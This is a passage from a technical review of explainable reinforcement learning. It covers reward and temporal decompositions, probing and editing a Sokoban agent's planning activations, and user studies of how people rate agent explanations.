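They then compared the average of the four critics with the agent's own Q-value. For the preferred allocation, the critics averaged 1.4098 and the agent's Q-value was 1.3614, a gap of about 3.5%. For the two alternatives, the critics averaged 1.3890 and 1.3562, while the agent's Q-values were 1.3610 and 1.2453. Both methods rank the three allocations in the same order, but the margins differ. The preferred allocation beats the first alternative by only 0.0004 in the agent's Q-values but by 0.0208 in the critics' averages,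 about 50 times as much. A user who asked why the agent had rejected that alternative would therefore see a convincing reason, even though the agent had rated the two almost equally.

Adding the critics doesn't change the agent, but it increased training time from 19.5 to 107.1 seconds because each critic takes about as long to train as the agent. The critics also separate only the events of the next step. Tsuchiya and colleagues tested whether the numbers were plausible and consistent, and left feedback from real users for later.

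### Building the explanation into the agent

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, took a more drastic approach. The designer chooses features that people understand, such as fuel use or damage to a base, and the agent learns to predict the discounted future total of each one. A second network, *C*, then calculates the Q-value from those predictions:

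$$Q(s,a)=C\big(\psi_1(s,a),\dots,\psi_n(s,a)\big).$$

Each subscripted ψ is the predicted total of one feature. Unlike ordinary successor features, these predictions need not combine as a weighted sum. The agent must compute its Q-values from the predictions from the start of training, so an existing agent can't simply adopt this design. The advantage is that the display shows the predictions the agent uses to choose its actions, whereas a belief map is a separate record that doesn't affect those choices.

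When *C* is a complicated function, it is hard to say how much each feature contributed. Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, a method that moves in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the preferred action's. Each feature's contribution is its total change multiplied by the average slope of *C* in that feature along that line. Suppose *C* multiplies the predictions for two features. The preferred action has predictions of 3 and 2, so its Q-value is 6, and the rejected action has 1 and 1, so its Q-value is 1. The first feature rises by 2 with an average slope of 1.5, so it contributes 3. The second rises by 1 with an average slope of 2, so it contributes 2, and the two contributions add up to the difference of 5 between the Q-values.

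With many features, the display shows only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If the contributions are 6, 3, 1, −4 and −1, the 6 alone is enough. This keeps the display small, but a viewer who sees only the 6 wouldn't know that the action has a serious drawback.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation *sound* if its contributions add up to the difference in Q-values. Like the consistency of belief maps, soundness doesn't guarantee that the predictions are right, so they tested the predictions separately. They ran the agent's current policy many times from a set of test states and compared the predicted totals with the simulated ones. They did this in Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a rocket, in cart-pole, and in Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II with thousands of possible actions. The average squared error was small by the end of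 training in all three. In cart-pole, it first rose sharply, because early in training the agent dropped the pole at once, which made its future easy to predict.

The agents also played as well as ordinary deep Q-learning agents. In Tug of War, the version with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%. An ordinary agent with the same 17-number bottleneck, but no assigned meanings for those numbers, consistently failed to learn. Human-chosen features can therefore help an agent learn as well as help people understand it, at least when the designers know the game well enough to choose them.

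Two of the examples exposed faults. The agent sensibly pushed the cart left when it was near the right-hand edge of its track, but it also pushed left in the mirror-image situation, near the left-hand edge. The explanation showed that keeping the pole upright had outweighed the danger of running off the track. In Tug of War, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it did too little to defend its bottom base. It predicted that more buildings would protect the base, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do at the top. Lin and colleagues found that it had probably never lost to this kind of attack in training, and they suggest training it against more varied opponents.

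In both cases, anyone watching could have seen that the agent had made a mistake. The display added a possible reason for the mistake. A good test of that reason would be to retrain the agent and see whether the fault went away. Lin and colleagues planned user studies to find out whether other people could use the explanations to identify flaws.

### When the rewards arrive

Towers and colleagues leave states out of the display. Their method, *Temporal Reward Decomposition*, replaces each Q-value with a list of the rewards the agent expects at each of the next *N* steps, plus one final number for everything later. For the drone choosing between the chest and the coins, the lists are

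| Action | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | From 4 steps on | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes give 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers going down only because the points start arriving sooner.

The network learns these lists by comparing each one with the list for the next state. Write *q* with a subscript for the current predictions and *q′* for those of the best action in the next state. With one number per step, the error that training reduces is

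$$L=(q_0-r)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(q_i-\gamma q'_{i-1}\right)^2+\left(q_N-\gamma\,(q'_{N-1}+q'_N)\right)^2.$$

A reward three steps away will be two steps away after the next move, so each prediction should equal γ times the next state's prediction for one step sooner. For instance, after the drone's first move down, the correct list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0. The list for going down starts with 0, the reward the drone has just received. Its other four entries come from multiplying the five numbers above by 0.95 and adding the last two together. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network only on the sum of its list, but it didn't learn the right breakdown.

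For Atari games played from images, they trained new agents to imitate existing ones, first for a million training steps on stored experience and then for four million steps of play. The scores below are for one set of training runs with lists covering 25 steps.

| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

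The retrained agents scored slightly higher, but they had also trained more, so the improvement can't be credited to the lists. The results do show that an agent can produce these lists without playing worse. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, and making the lists longer did no noticeable harm.

In Space Invaders, the lists show a peak every eight or nine steps, when the agent expects to hit an alien. The first two peaks are sharp and the later ones spread over several steps, as expected when the timing becomes less certain. Because these agents count every positive reward as 1, the height of a peak, once the discount is removed, is the estimated chance of scoring at that step. In another game, Seaquest, subtracting the list for waiting from the list for firing gives an upward spike and then a downward spike, because the agent expects the same reward either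 way, but slightly later if it waits.

These readings make sense, but Towers and colleagues' numerical checks don't test them. The checks measured the game score and how closely the sum of each list matched the original agent's Q-value, so a list with the right sum but the wrong timing would pass both. A more direct test would record when the points arrived and compare those times with the peaks.

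Looking further ahead makes the lists longer, so Towers and colleagues also tried combining several steps into one entry. With three entries that each cover two steps, the drone's list for going down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81, and its list for going up becomes 0, 0 and 3.26. A viewer can still compare the routes but can no longer see exactly when each coin arrives.

Even when the method gives a separate entry for each step, a viewer can't tell from the entries where the agent is going. In the two-room building, going left and going right both produce the list 0, 0 and 1.62, although their belief maps have nothing in common. The tests on Atari involved no people, but people have seen the display in later experiments.

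### The chance of an event at each step

Ruggeri and colleagues combine the two approaches. With their *Temporal Policy Decomposition*, the user names some events, such as picking up the passenger or running out of fuel, and the display gives the chance of each event at each future step. If the events cover every possibility without overlapping, and each has a fixed reward, the Q-value is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_k r_k\sum_{h\ge 0}\gamma^h E_{k,h}(s,a),$$

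where *r* with subscript *k* is the reward for event *k*, and *E* is the chance that it happens *h* steps from now. The inner sum is the expected visits to the event. A belief map for these events would show only that sum, so Ruggeri and colleagues' display contains everything in the map and the timing as well.

For each event, the predictors first learn running totals that cover the present step, the first two steps, the first three, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and removing the discount gives the chance of the event at a single step. After going left in the two-room building, for example, the discounted totals for acting in G1 are 0, 0 and 0.81. The last difference is 0.81, and dividing it by 0.9² gives a chance of 1 at the third step. This method lets the predictors learn from an agent that is exploring. Recordings of the finished agent would contain very few examples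 of the actions it rejects, and a contrastive explanation needs those examples too.

Separating the steps still doesn't show which events happen in the same run. In the slippery hall, the display would show an 80% chance of corridor L and 20% of corridor R at the second step, then an 80% chance of G1 and 20% of G2 at the third. It would look the same if the corridors crossed and some runs through L ended in G2, as long as the totals at each step didn't change.

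Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a harder taxi task. The taxi holds up to 20 units of fuel, uses one per move, and gains two each time it refuels. One move in ten fails because of traffic but still uses fuel. The agent receives a reward of 10 for a pickup, 20 for a drop-off, −1 for each move, and −100 for running out of fuel or attempting an invalid action. The passenger's starting point and destination are fixed. The researchers trained separate predictors for six events on a near-optimal agent, leaving the agent unchanged.

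In one example, the taxi starts with ten units of fuel. The display shows a likely pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With nine units, the taxi is likely to refuel between steps 4 and 12 and picks up the passenger only from about step 18. The user can see that having one unit less changes the plan. Even with ten units, the display shows some chance of refuelling, because early traffic can make the agent change course.

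A second example compares moving south, which the agent prefers, with moving east. After moving south, the taxi will probably drop off the passenger at step 7, but it has about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. That figure is plausible because traffic has a 47% chance of stopping at least one of six moves. Moving east leads to a longer route with a refuelling stop. The risk of running out of fuel is similar on both routes, and the agent prefers south because it avoids the penalties of the longer trip.

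The task is small enough that Ruggeri and colleagues could calculate the true chances from its rules. They did so for the states that came up in 10,000 episodes, and repeated the evaluation over ten runs. The table shows the typical error (the square root of their mean squared error) and the average of the largest errors, both in percentage points.

| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Typical error, other actions | Largest error, other actions |
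|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 1.4 | 12 | 1.0 | 44 |
| Pickup | 1.0 | 18 | 1.0 | 21 |
| Refuelling | 0.7 | 23 | 1.3 | 21 |
| Failure | 0.2 | 17 | 0.3 | 34 |
| Traffic | 1.6 | 28 | 1.6 | 48 |
| Move | 2.2 | 28 | 2.4 | 78 |

This test gives the clearest evidence in this section that a display is accurate, because it compares every predicted chance with a known answer. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. The typical errors support that conclusion, though averages overstate accuracy here because at most steps the true chance of a drop-off or a failure is close to zero and easy to predict. The largest errors are more worrying for contrastive explanations, because someone who asks why the agent didn't take another action might see a prediction that is wrong by 44 or even 78 points, and the display wouldn't indicate the error.

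The predictors mostly err by underestimating chances, because they start at zero and errors in the short totals carry over into the longer ones. The display calculates the chance that the episode has ended by subtracting all the other chances from 1, so the result includes the missing probability. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore label that part of the display "terminated/unknown".

Ruggeri and colleagues also suggest using the display to adjust the reward, though they didn't test this in their experiments. If the taxi takes too many risks with ten units of fuel, an engineer could increase the penalty for running out, using the formula for the Q-value to estimate how large it should be. Suppose that driving straight to the passenger has 0.05 expected failures and refuelling first has 0.01, and that driving straight is otherwise worth 8 points more. The two choices are then equally good when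 the penalty is 8 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 200, so a larger penalty should make the taxi refuel first. This is only a first estimate, because the new penalty may also change the agent's other decisions.

### Simulating instead of learning

Newer methods often return to forward simulation, which needs no extra training. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets an engineer ask questions about a trained controller in ordinary language. When the engineer asks what the controller expects to achieve, the system runs the controller forward in a simulator and splits the rewards by time and by purpose. To split them by purpose, a language model rewrites the reward function so that it returns each component separately. Another language model then explains the resulting graph in words.

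The researchers tested the system on a controller that pumps water between four tanks to keep two of them at set levels. Using GPT-4.1, the system matched questions to the right explanation tool 96.7% of the time. This matching is useful for engineers who don't know which tool they need, but its accuracy doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct or whether anyone understood them. The researchers assessed the explanations by looking at examples.

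Lin and colleagues had earlier objected that forward simulation isn't tied to the calculation behind the agent's preference, and that running it whenever someone wants an explanation can require a lot of computation or be impossible.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that shows several possible futures as a tree. SPOT draws 100 actions from the agent's policy in the current state and makes a branch for each different action, labelled with how often it was drawn. It simulates each different action once, then repeats the process from the resulting states. The tree shows future states and rewards and, unlike a belief map, which state leads to which. SPOT requires a simulator and access to the policy, but no retraining.

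Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough samples, the most common branch will be the agent's most probable action. The result is reassuring but fairly modest, since one can usually read those probabilities directly from the agent. The branch counts also reflect only randomness in the policy. Because SPOT simulates each action once, a tree for the slippery hall would show the agent either reaching corridor L or sliding into corridor R, but not both.

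For agents that choose by Q-values, SPOT has to convert the values into probabilities, and the result depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, Q-values of 2 and 1 become probabilities of 73% and 27%. If every reward were ten times larger, the agent would behave the same way, but the second action's probability would fall below 0.01%, and that action would almost certainly be missing from a tree built with 100 samples.

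Gozlan and Goldman demonstrated SPOT on a simulated junction, where an agent recommends which traffic light to turn green and a human operator decides whether to accept. Each tree covered the next three steps, or 15 seconds. The researchers blocked a lane with a stationary car beyond the range of the agent's sensors, so the agent's input looked normal while a queue built up. Two steps after the blockage began, SPOT advised the operator to choose a different light. Fifty steps later, it advised trusting the agent. SHAP, a standard method that scores how much each input affected the current choice, did not reveal the growing queue.

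The advantage over SHAP comes partly from the simulator. The trees could reflect the blockage only if the simulated road contained the stationary car. At a real junction, someone would first have to report the car and add it to the simulation. The example also lacks a comparison with the same moment on a clear road, so the advice to intervene may have been unrelated to the blockage.

Gozlan and Goldman plan to study how operators use the advice. They could already test whether the advice is good by having the simulator change the light as SPOT recommends and measuring how long the cars wait.

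## Reading planned visits from a trained network's activations

A belief map has no effect on an agent's choices. But in some trained networks, the *activations*, which are the numbers passed between layers to compute an action, contain information about where the agent is going. Researchers can read this information after training. They can also overwrite it to see whether the agent goes somewhere else, which is similar to how a NeurIPS reviewer wanted Yau and colleagues to test their maps.

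The best-studied example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network with a memory that it updates several times before each move. It learned from reward alone, without a simulator or a search procedure. Yet it solves more levels when made to stand still for a few steps first, which suggests that it uses the time to plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside one such agent, which solves 97.3% of unseen levels.

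### Decoding arrows from activations

The board has 8 by 8 squares, and each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers encode two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They labeled each square with both directions, using "never" for an event that wouldn't happen again in that episode. Because the labels depend on what the agent does later, they ran it for 3,000 episodes and filled them in afterwards.

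They then trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers. For each label *k*, a probe has a list of weights **w**, which it multiplies by the square's activations **g** and adds up:

$$\text{score}_k=\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{g}.$$

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With 32 activations and five labels, it has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. If its predictions are good, the network must have done most of the computation needed to make them.

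Roughly four squares in five have the label "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and averaged it over the five labels. A perfect score is 1. The baseline is a probe of the same kind that is given the board instead of the activations. The ranges below cover the three layers.

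| Prediction | Activations, one square | Board, one square | Activations, 3 × 3 squares | Board, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very easy to beat because it must make the same prediction for every empty square. The 3 × 3 baseline is a fairer comparison, but it still performs far worse.

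Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left in three steps". Probes for these actions had 10,240 weights and took a whole layer's activations as input, but they beat their baseline only slightly. The network seems to organise its plan by place, like a map of visits, rather than by time.

### How the plan changes with extra computation

The network does three rounds of computation per step. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds, the decoded labels became steadily more accurate.

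Specially built levels show how the agent uses extra time to correct its plan. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto the near target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish the level. With a corridor of length 2, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. For lengths of 6, 10 and 14, it needed one, two and three extra steps to do the same. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first included the push that blocks the corridor. Over the following rounds, a path grew backwards from the far end, and once it reached the entrance, the plan changed to moving the first box out of the way.

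When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the decoded plan switched to the new route in some levels but not others.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses these labels, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weights for a label to the activations of a chosen square, which raises that label's score there. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They used these edits to mark the short route "never" and put an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

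| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly matter, but the random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random vectors. Some random edits probably steered the agent away from the short route for reasons unrelated to its plan. Edits that are too strong also fail, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations unlike any the network normally produces.

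A second experiment is more convincing because the edits made the agent play better. A crude disturbance could easily make an agent take a worse route, but it is unlikely to make it solve a puzzle. The researchers used 200 more corridor levels, all of which the agent failed unless it had extra time to think. They marked the target at the mouth of the corridor as a square that the agent would later step onto, without changing the labels for the box beside it. When they made this edit at the second layer, the agent usually moved the box aside and solved the level.

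### Box plans and agent plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a very similar network and tried editing its activations on ordinary difficult levels. Their more precise edit set the score of the desired direction to a chosen level and the scores of the other directions to zero. They also probed for the next box and the next target.

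| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case measure counts a success if the edit works for any of the alternative directions, because the agent tends not to follow an edit that would trap a box. By either measure, the box plan strongly affects behaviour and the others have little effect, although two of them can be decoded fairly well.

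Bush and colleagues got success rates above 90% in levels they built so that the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes. The tests by Taufeeque and colleagues included steps on which the agent was pushing a box, when the box plan largely determines where it goes, which may explain their weak result for the agent's direction. The same arrow can therefore guide the agent on one step and merely accompany its movement on another, and a picture of the arrows doesn't distinguish the two.

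### How the network builds its plan

The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers per square, and each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a grid of values called a *channel*. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as *path channels*. For example, a high value in a "right" channel for boxes means a box on that square will go right.

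The network first activates short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Small grids of weights, called *kernels*, then extend the segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between two directions. They also found the same kinds of kernel in four other trained networks.

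This mechanism supports Bush and colleagues' earlier suggestion, based on pictures of decoded plans, that the agent searches in both directions. The researchers also used the mechanism to get an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, by making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times stronger.

They then tested whether the agent needs these channels. Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from earlier computation reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

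Editing the path channels directly also worked better than editing through the earlier probes. For the agent's movements, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, so the probe was partly responsible for the earlier failure. For boxes, it rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, an increase within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal representation" because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. That conclusion fits the results for the agent's movements but seems too strong for the box probe.

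The mechanism also shows how a plan can mislead someone about the agent's objective. The values in the path channels don't reflect a path's length, and a short path usually wins because it is the first to connect a box to a target. An observer might instead conclude that the agent counts steps, since it usually takes short routes and the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They consider this difference from the training reward benign, but the decoded plans alone would not have revealed it.

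### When decoded information goes unused

A study of language models gives a clearer example of information that researchers can decode but the agent doesn't act on. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three models navigate small mazes and trained linear probes to estimate how good each move was. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. On a simulated shopping site, the probe was right and the model wrong in about 40% to 44% of cases.

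Although the probe's direction was useful for reading the information, changing the activations along it had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction learned from how the activations change when the values of the actions change. A controller using both the probe and this direction raised the largest model's average shopping score from 0.358 to 0.452.

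The two kinds of probe also learned from different labels. The Sokoban probes learned to predict what the agent would do, whereas the maze probe learned which moves were good, using distances the researchers had calculated. A probe trained on correct answers may combine facts that the model itself never combines. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids a related problem by making its decoder produce a whole plan at once. A decoder that gave one action at a time could use its early answers to work out the later ones.

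Even a probe that accurately predicts the agent's own behaviour doesn't show where in the network the plan has its effect. Bush and colleagues trained a nine-layer version of the Sokoban agent. The box probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to the box's route worked far better at layer 6.

A successful edit shows that the network responds to a pattern, but the response could come from side effects of the edit. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) argues that an edit should change the intended information without broadly corrupting the rest, and that researchers should compare it with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. A failed edit is harder to interpret, since the researchers may have changed the wrong numbers. In Sokoban, the successful edits, the loss of performance after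 erasing the path channels and the account of the kernels all support the conclusion that the agent uses its box plans. The evidence for the agent's own arrows is weaker and depends on whether the agent is pushing a box.

### Decoded plans and belief maps

On a board, a decoded plan looks much like a belief map. In the two-room building, an agent about to go left would have arrows on corridor L and room G1, the same places that are shaded on its belief map. But an arrow shows only the next visit, while a belief map also counts later ones. Multiplying arrows by rewards doesn't give a Q-value, so decoded plans have no equivalent of the consistency check.

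The probes also learn only from what the agent does, so they can't show what it would expect after an action it rejects. This means they can't produce a contrastive map. But they don't require any change to the agent's training, and researchers can test whether the agent uses the information the probes find.

Since the labels come from recorded runs, a probe in effect learns to predict the result of forward simulation from the agent's activations. It can still reveal a mistaken expectation, as it did in the blocked corridors, where the early plan included a route the agent could never complete. A belief map instead records the experience behind a value estimate.

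These results are consistent with the value-ambiguity theorem, which concerns what one can recover from Q-values alone. The probes use the network's activations and learn from thousands of recorded games. The Sokoban agent outputs a score for each action and a single value for the current state, not Q-values. Bush and colleagues also had to train new probes for each stage of the agent's training that they studied, so their probes are the kind of agent-specific explainer that Yau and colleagues accepted was possible.

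### How far the method extends

Sokoban suits this method unusually well because the boards are small, nothing happens by chance, and the network has a set of activations for each square. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of similar plans in a more ordinary network without memory. In a small version of Pac-Man, their original label for the agent's movements didn't work. After some experimentation, they found that probes could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps, but they suspect that this label only correlates with what the agent plans.

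Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, reused the probes on new Sokoban agents. The plan decoded from a four-layer agent was at first more complete than the one from a two-layer agent, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps and played almost as well. The probes are useful for comparing agents of the same general kind.

Before probing a new kind of agent, someone has to guess what to look for. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the published results. Their system recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. It did better at probing than at interventions, and it missed the two-way search. Other AI systems recovered less than 20%, apparently because they chose unsuitable things to probe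 for early on.

The Sokoban studies also didn't test how the pictures affect other viewers. The researchers interpreted the arrows themselves, having chosen the labels and, in many cases, built the levels to make the plans easy to see. A useful experiment would show the arrows to people who hadn't worked on the agent and ask them where it will go next and whether it is trying to save steps.

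## Experiments on how people rate explanations and predict behaviour

Researchers seldom test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents on the people who are supposed to use them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* counts 238 papers directly within the field, none later than 2024. Only 55 ran a user study, and only 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, so at least 128 did neither. The survey notes that Milani and colleagues had already pointed out the shortage of user studies in their 2024 review.

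Some of the studies that involved people asked whether participants liked an explanation or felt they understood it. Others asked questions with a right answer, such as what the agent would do next or why it had failed. *RACCER* (2023), which explains an agent by showing changed situations in which it would act differently, has separate parts of its user study to test whether people understand the agent's behaviour, test whether they understand its preferences, and ask how satisfied they are.

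### Expected visits in sentences

Eleven years before belief maps, *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) used expected visits in written explanations. Its system explains the advice of a planner that already knows the rewards and the probability of every outcome, so the expected visits are exact, without learning errors. In the main example, the planner recommends pairs of elective courses to students at the University of Waterloo. The probabilities come from the records of 14,000 undergraduates, and the rewards are for completing degree requirements. One explanation was that taking courses CS343 and CS448 would probably lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action".

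The course task has 117.4 million states, far too many to list. But states with the same reward contribute equally to the value of an action, so the system can add their visits together and write one sentence for each level of reward. There are two degree requirements, each either met or unmet, so an explanation needs at most four sentences. The system would never separately mention a place like corridor L in the two-room building, which gives no reward.

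The system then looks for the fewest sentences that prove the recommended action best. Suppose it includes only the sentences in a set *E*. It works out the least that the action could be worth if the reader knew nothing else:

$$V_E=\sum_{i\in E}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{j\notin E}\lambda_j r_{\min}.$$

Here λ is the expected number of visits to a group of states and *r* is the reward there. The formula uses the lowest possible reward for every sentence left out. If the total still exceeds the value of every other action, the sentences in *E* are sufficient. *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a shorter paper by the same three researchers, defines the *gain* from including a sentence as λ times the difference between *r* and the lowest reward. The system sorts the sentences by gain and adds them from the highest gain down until the total exceeds the value of the second-best action.

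For example, suppose that finishing six electives is worth 10 points, covering three subject areas is worth 4, and failing at either is worth nothing. The recommended courses have 0.86 expected visits to the first outcome and 0.9 to the second, so they are worth 8.6 + 3.6 = 12.2. If the next-best pair of courses is worth 8, the sentence about the six electives is enough, because 8.6 is already more than 8. If the next-best pair is worth 9, the explanation needs both sentences, because 8.6 is less than 9.

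In the course task, one sentence was enough in 134 of the 182 states that Khan and colleagues tried, and two were enough in the rest. They also tested a planner that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Its explanations, which are for caregivers, needed two to six sentences out of a possible 19. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the two-room building, where going left and going right are equally good, no set of sentences could prove that going left is better.

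But a reader can't check the proof, because the sentences give neither the rewards nor the value of the second-best action. The phrase "as high as any other action" is also imprecise. The system uses it whenever the recommended action has the most visits but fewer than twice as many as the next, so the next-highest figure after that 0.86 could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.86.

The worst outcome never appears in an explanation, because its reward is already the lowest possible and its gain is therefore zero. Khan and colleagues suggest that an explanation covers dead ends implicitly, because the best action rarely leads to them. But if a robot chose its route only to avoid a staircase, the explanation would describe how often it reached safe floor, without mentioning the staircase.

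Discounting also makes expected visits hard to interpret in the handwashing task. One explanation gives 12.71 expected visits to states in which the system issues no prompt. A caregiver who knew that the task lasts 100 steps might take this to mean about 13 steps without a prompt. With a discount factor of 0.95, though, the visits over 100 steps can add up to only about 19.9, so 12.71 visits represent almost two-thirds of the discounted time. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that users may need to be told about the discount when a number looks odd.

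### What the students thought

Khan and colleagues showed 37 computer science students five recommendations each. The system had produced the explanations for three, and human advisers had written the explanations for the other two. Each student rated the system's three explanations, giving 111 ratings.

In 59% of those ratings, the students said they understood the explanation without further information, and in 76% they believed it was accurate. In 71%, they said it gave them extra information that helped them decide. But in 69% they wanted to know more, mainly about things left out of the planner, such as their interests, their career plans and how hard the courses were.

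The students also compared the two kinds of explanation. The percentages in this table are shares of the 37 students.

| Students' choice | System's explanation | Adviser's explanation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 11% | 32% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 16% | 38% | 46% |
| Easiest to understand | 3% | 65% | 32% |

Students initially disagreed with 26 of the 111 recommendations, and changed their minds about nine of them after reading the explanations. This suggests that the explanations can persuade people, but no group saw the recommendations without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds simply by thinking about the choice for longer. The students also weren't necessarily right to be persuaded, since the planner's recommendations are based on degree requirements and may be a poor choice for someone who can't stand the subject.

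Khan and colleagues could have tested understanding by asking students what the planner's goal was. The correct answer is to meet the degree requirements within three terms, whatever the student enjoys. Students' requests for information about interests and careers may mean that many had noticed this, but a student could make the same request without knowing whether the planner already used that information.

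### Which explanations people prefer

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, also described an agent's future in words, but they obtained it by simulation. Their example agent crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The agent works with coordinates, which mean little to a user, so small classifiers translate its states into terms such as "next to the forest". The designer marks each possible outcome as good or bad. The system then simulates the policy for a set number of steps, taking the most probable transition each time, and fills in a template with the situations and outcomes it met.

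A user can also ask about a whole alternative plan, for instance why the agent goes up and then right instead of right to the wall and then up. To simulate the alternative, the system adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user suggested:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a).$$

*Q_t* is what the agent learned, and *Q_I* is the bonus. The rewards used to calculate the bonus are multiplied by exp(−(*d*/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the current state. At a distance of 3σ, this factor is about one ten-thousandth, so the agent has returned to its own policy. The explanation then lists the consequences that one plan has and the other lacks.

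In a pilot survey, 82 people read pairs of sample explanations about the grid and chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent. They then reported which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations of the whole policy over explanations of a single action, and explanations with a lot of information over those with little. The researchers warn that the best next move in this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of one action may have seemed pointless. The participants also never had to use an explanation, for example to predict a move.

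This preference for more information counts against contrastive explanations, whose main appeal is that they leave out whatever the two options share. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared them with complete explanations in a user study. People often preferred the complete ones, which were never worse, at least when they were of a reasonable size. The study did not use belief maps, but it somewhat supports the layout Yau and colleagues chose for the taxi, which puts both full maps next to the differences.

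Ratings like these can't show that anyone has understood an agent's objective, because an explanation that names the wrong goal can be just as clear and detailed as one that names the right goal. "The agent goes left to reach G1" is a satisfying sentence whether the reward is in room G1 or in the corridor. Neither Khan and colleagues nor van der Waa and colleagues included deliberately false explanations to see whether people rated them lower, which would have tested how far ratings depend on the truth.

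### Judging players from video clips

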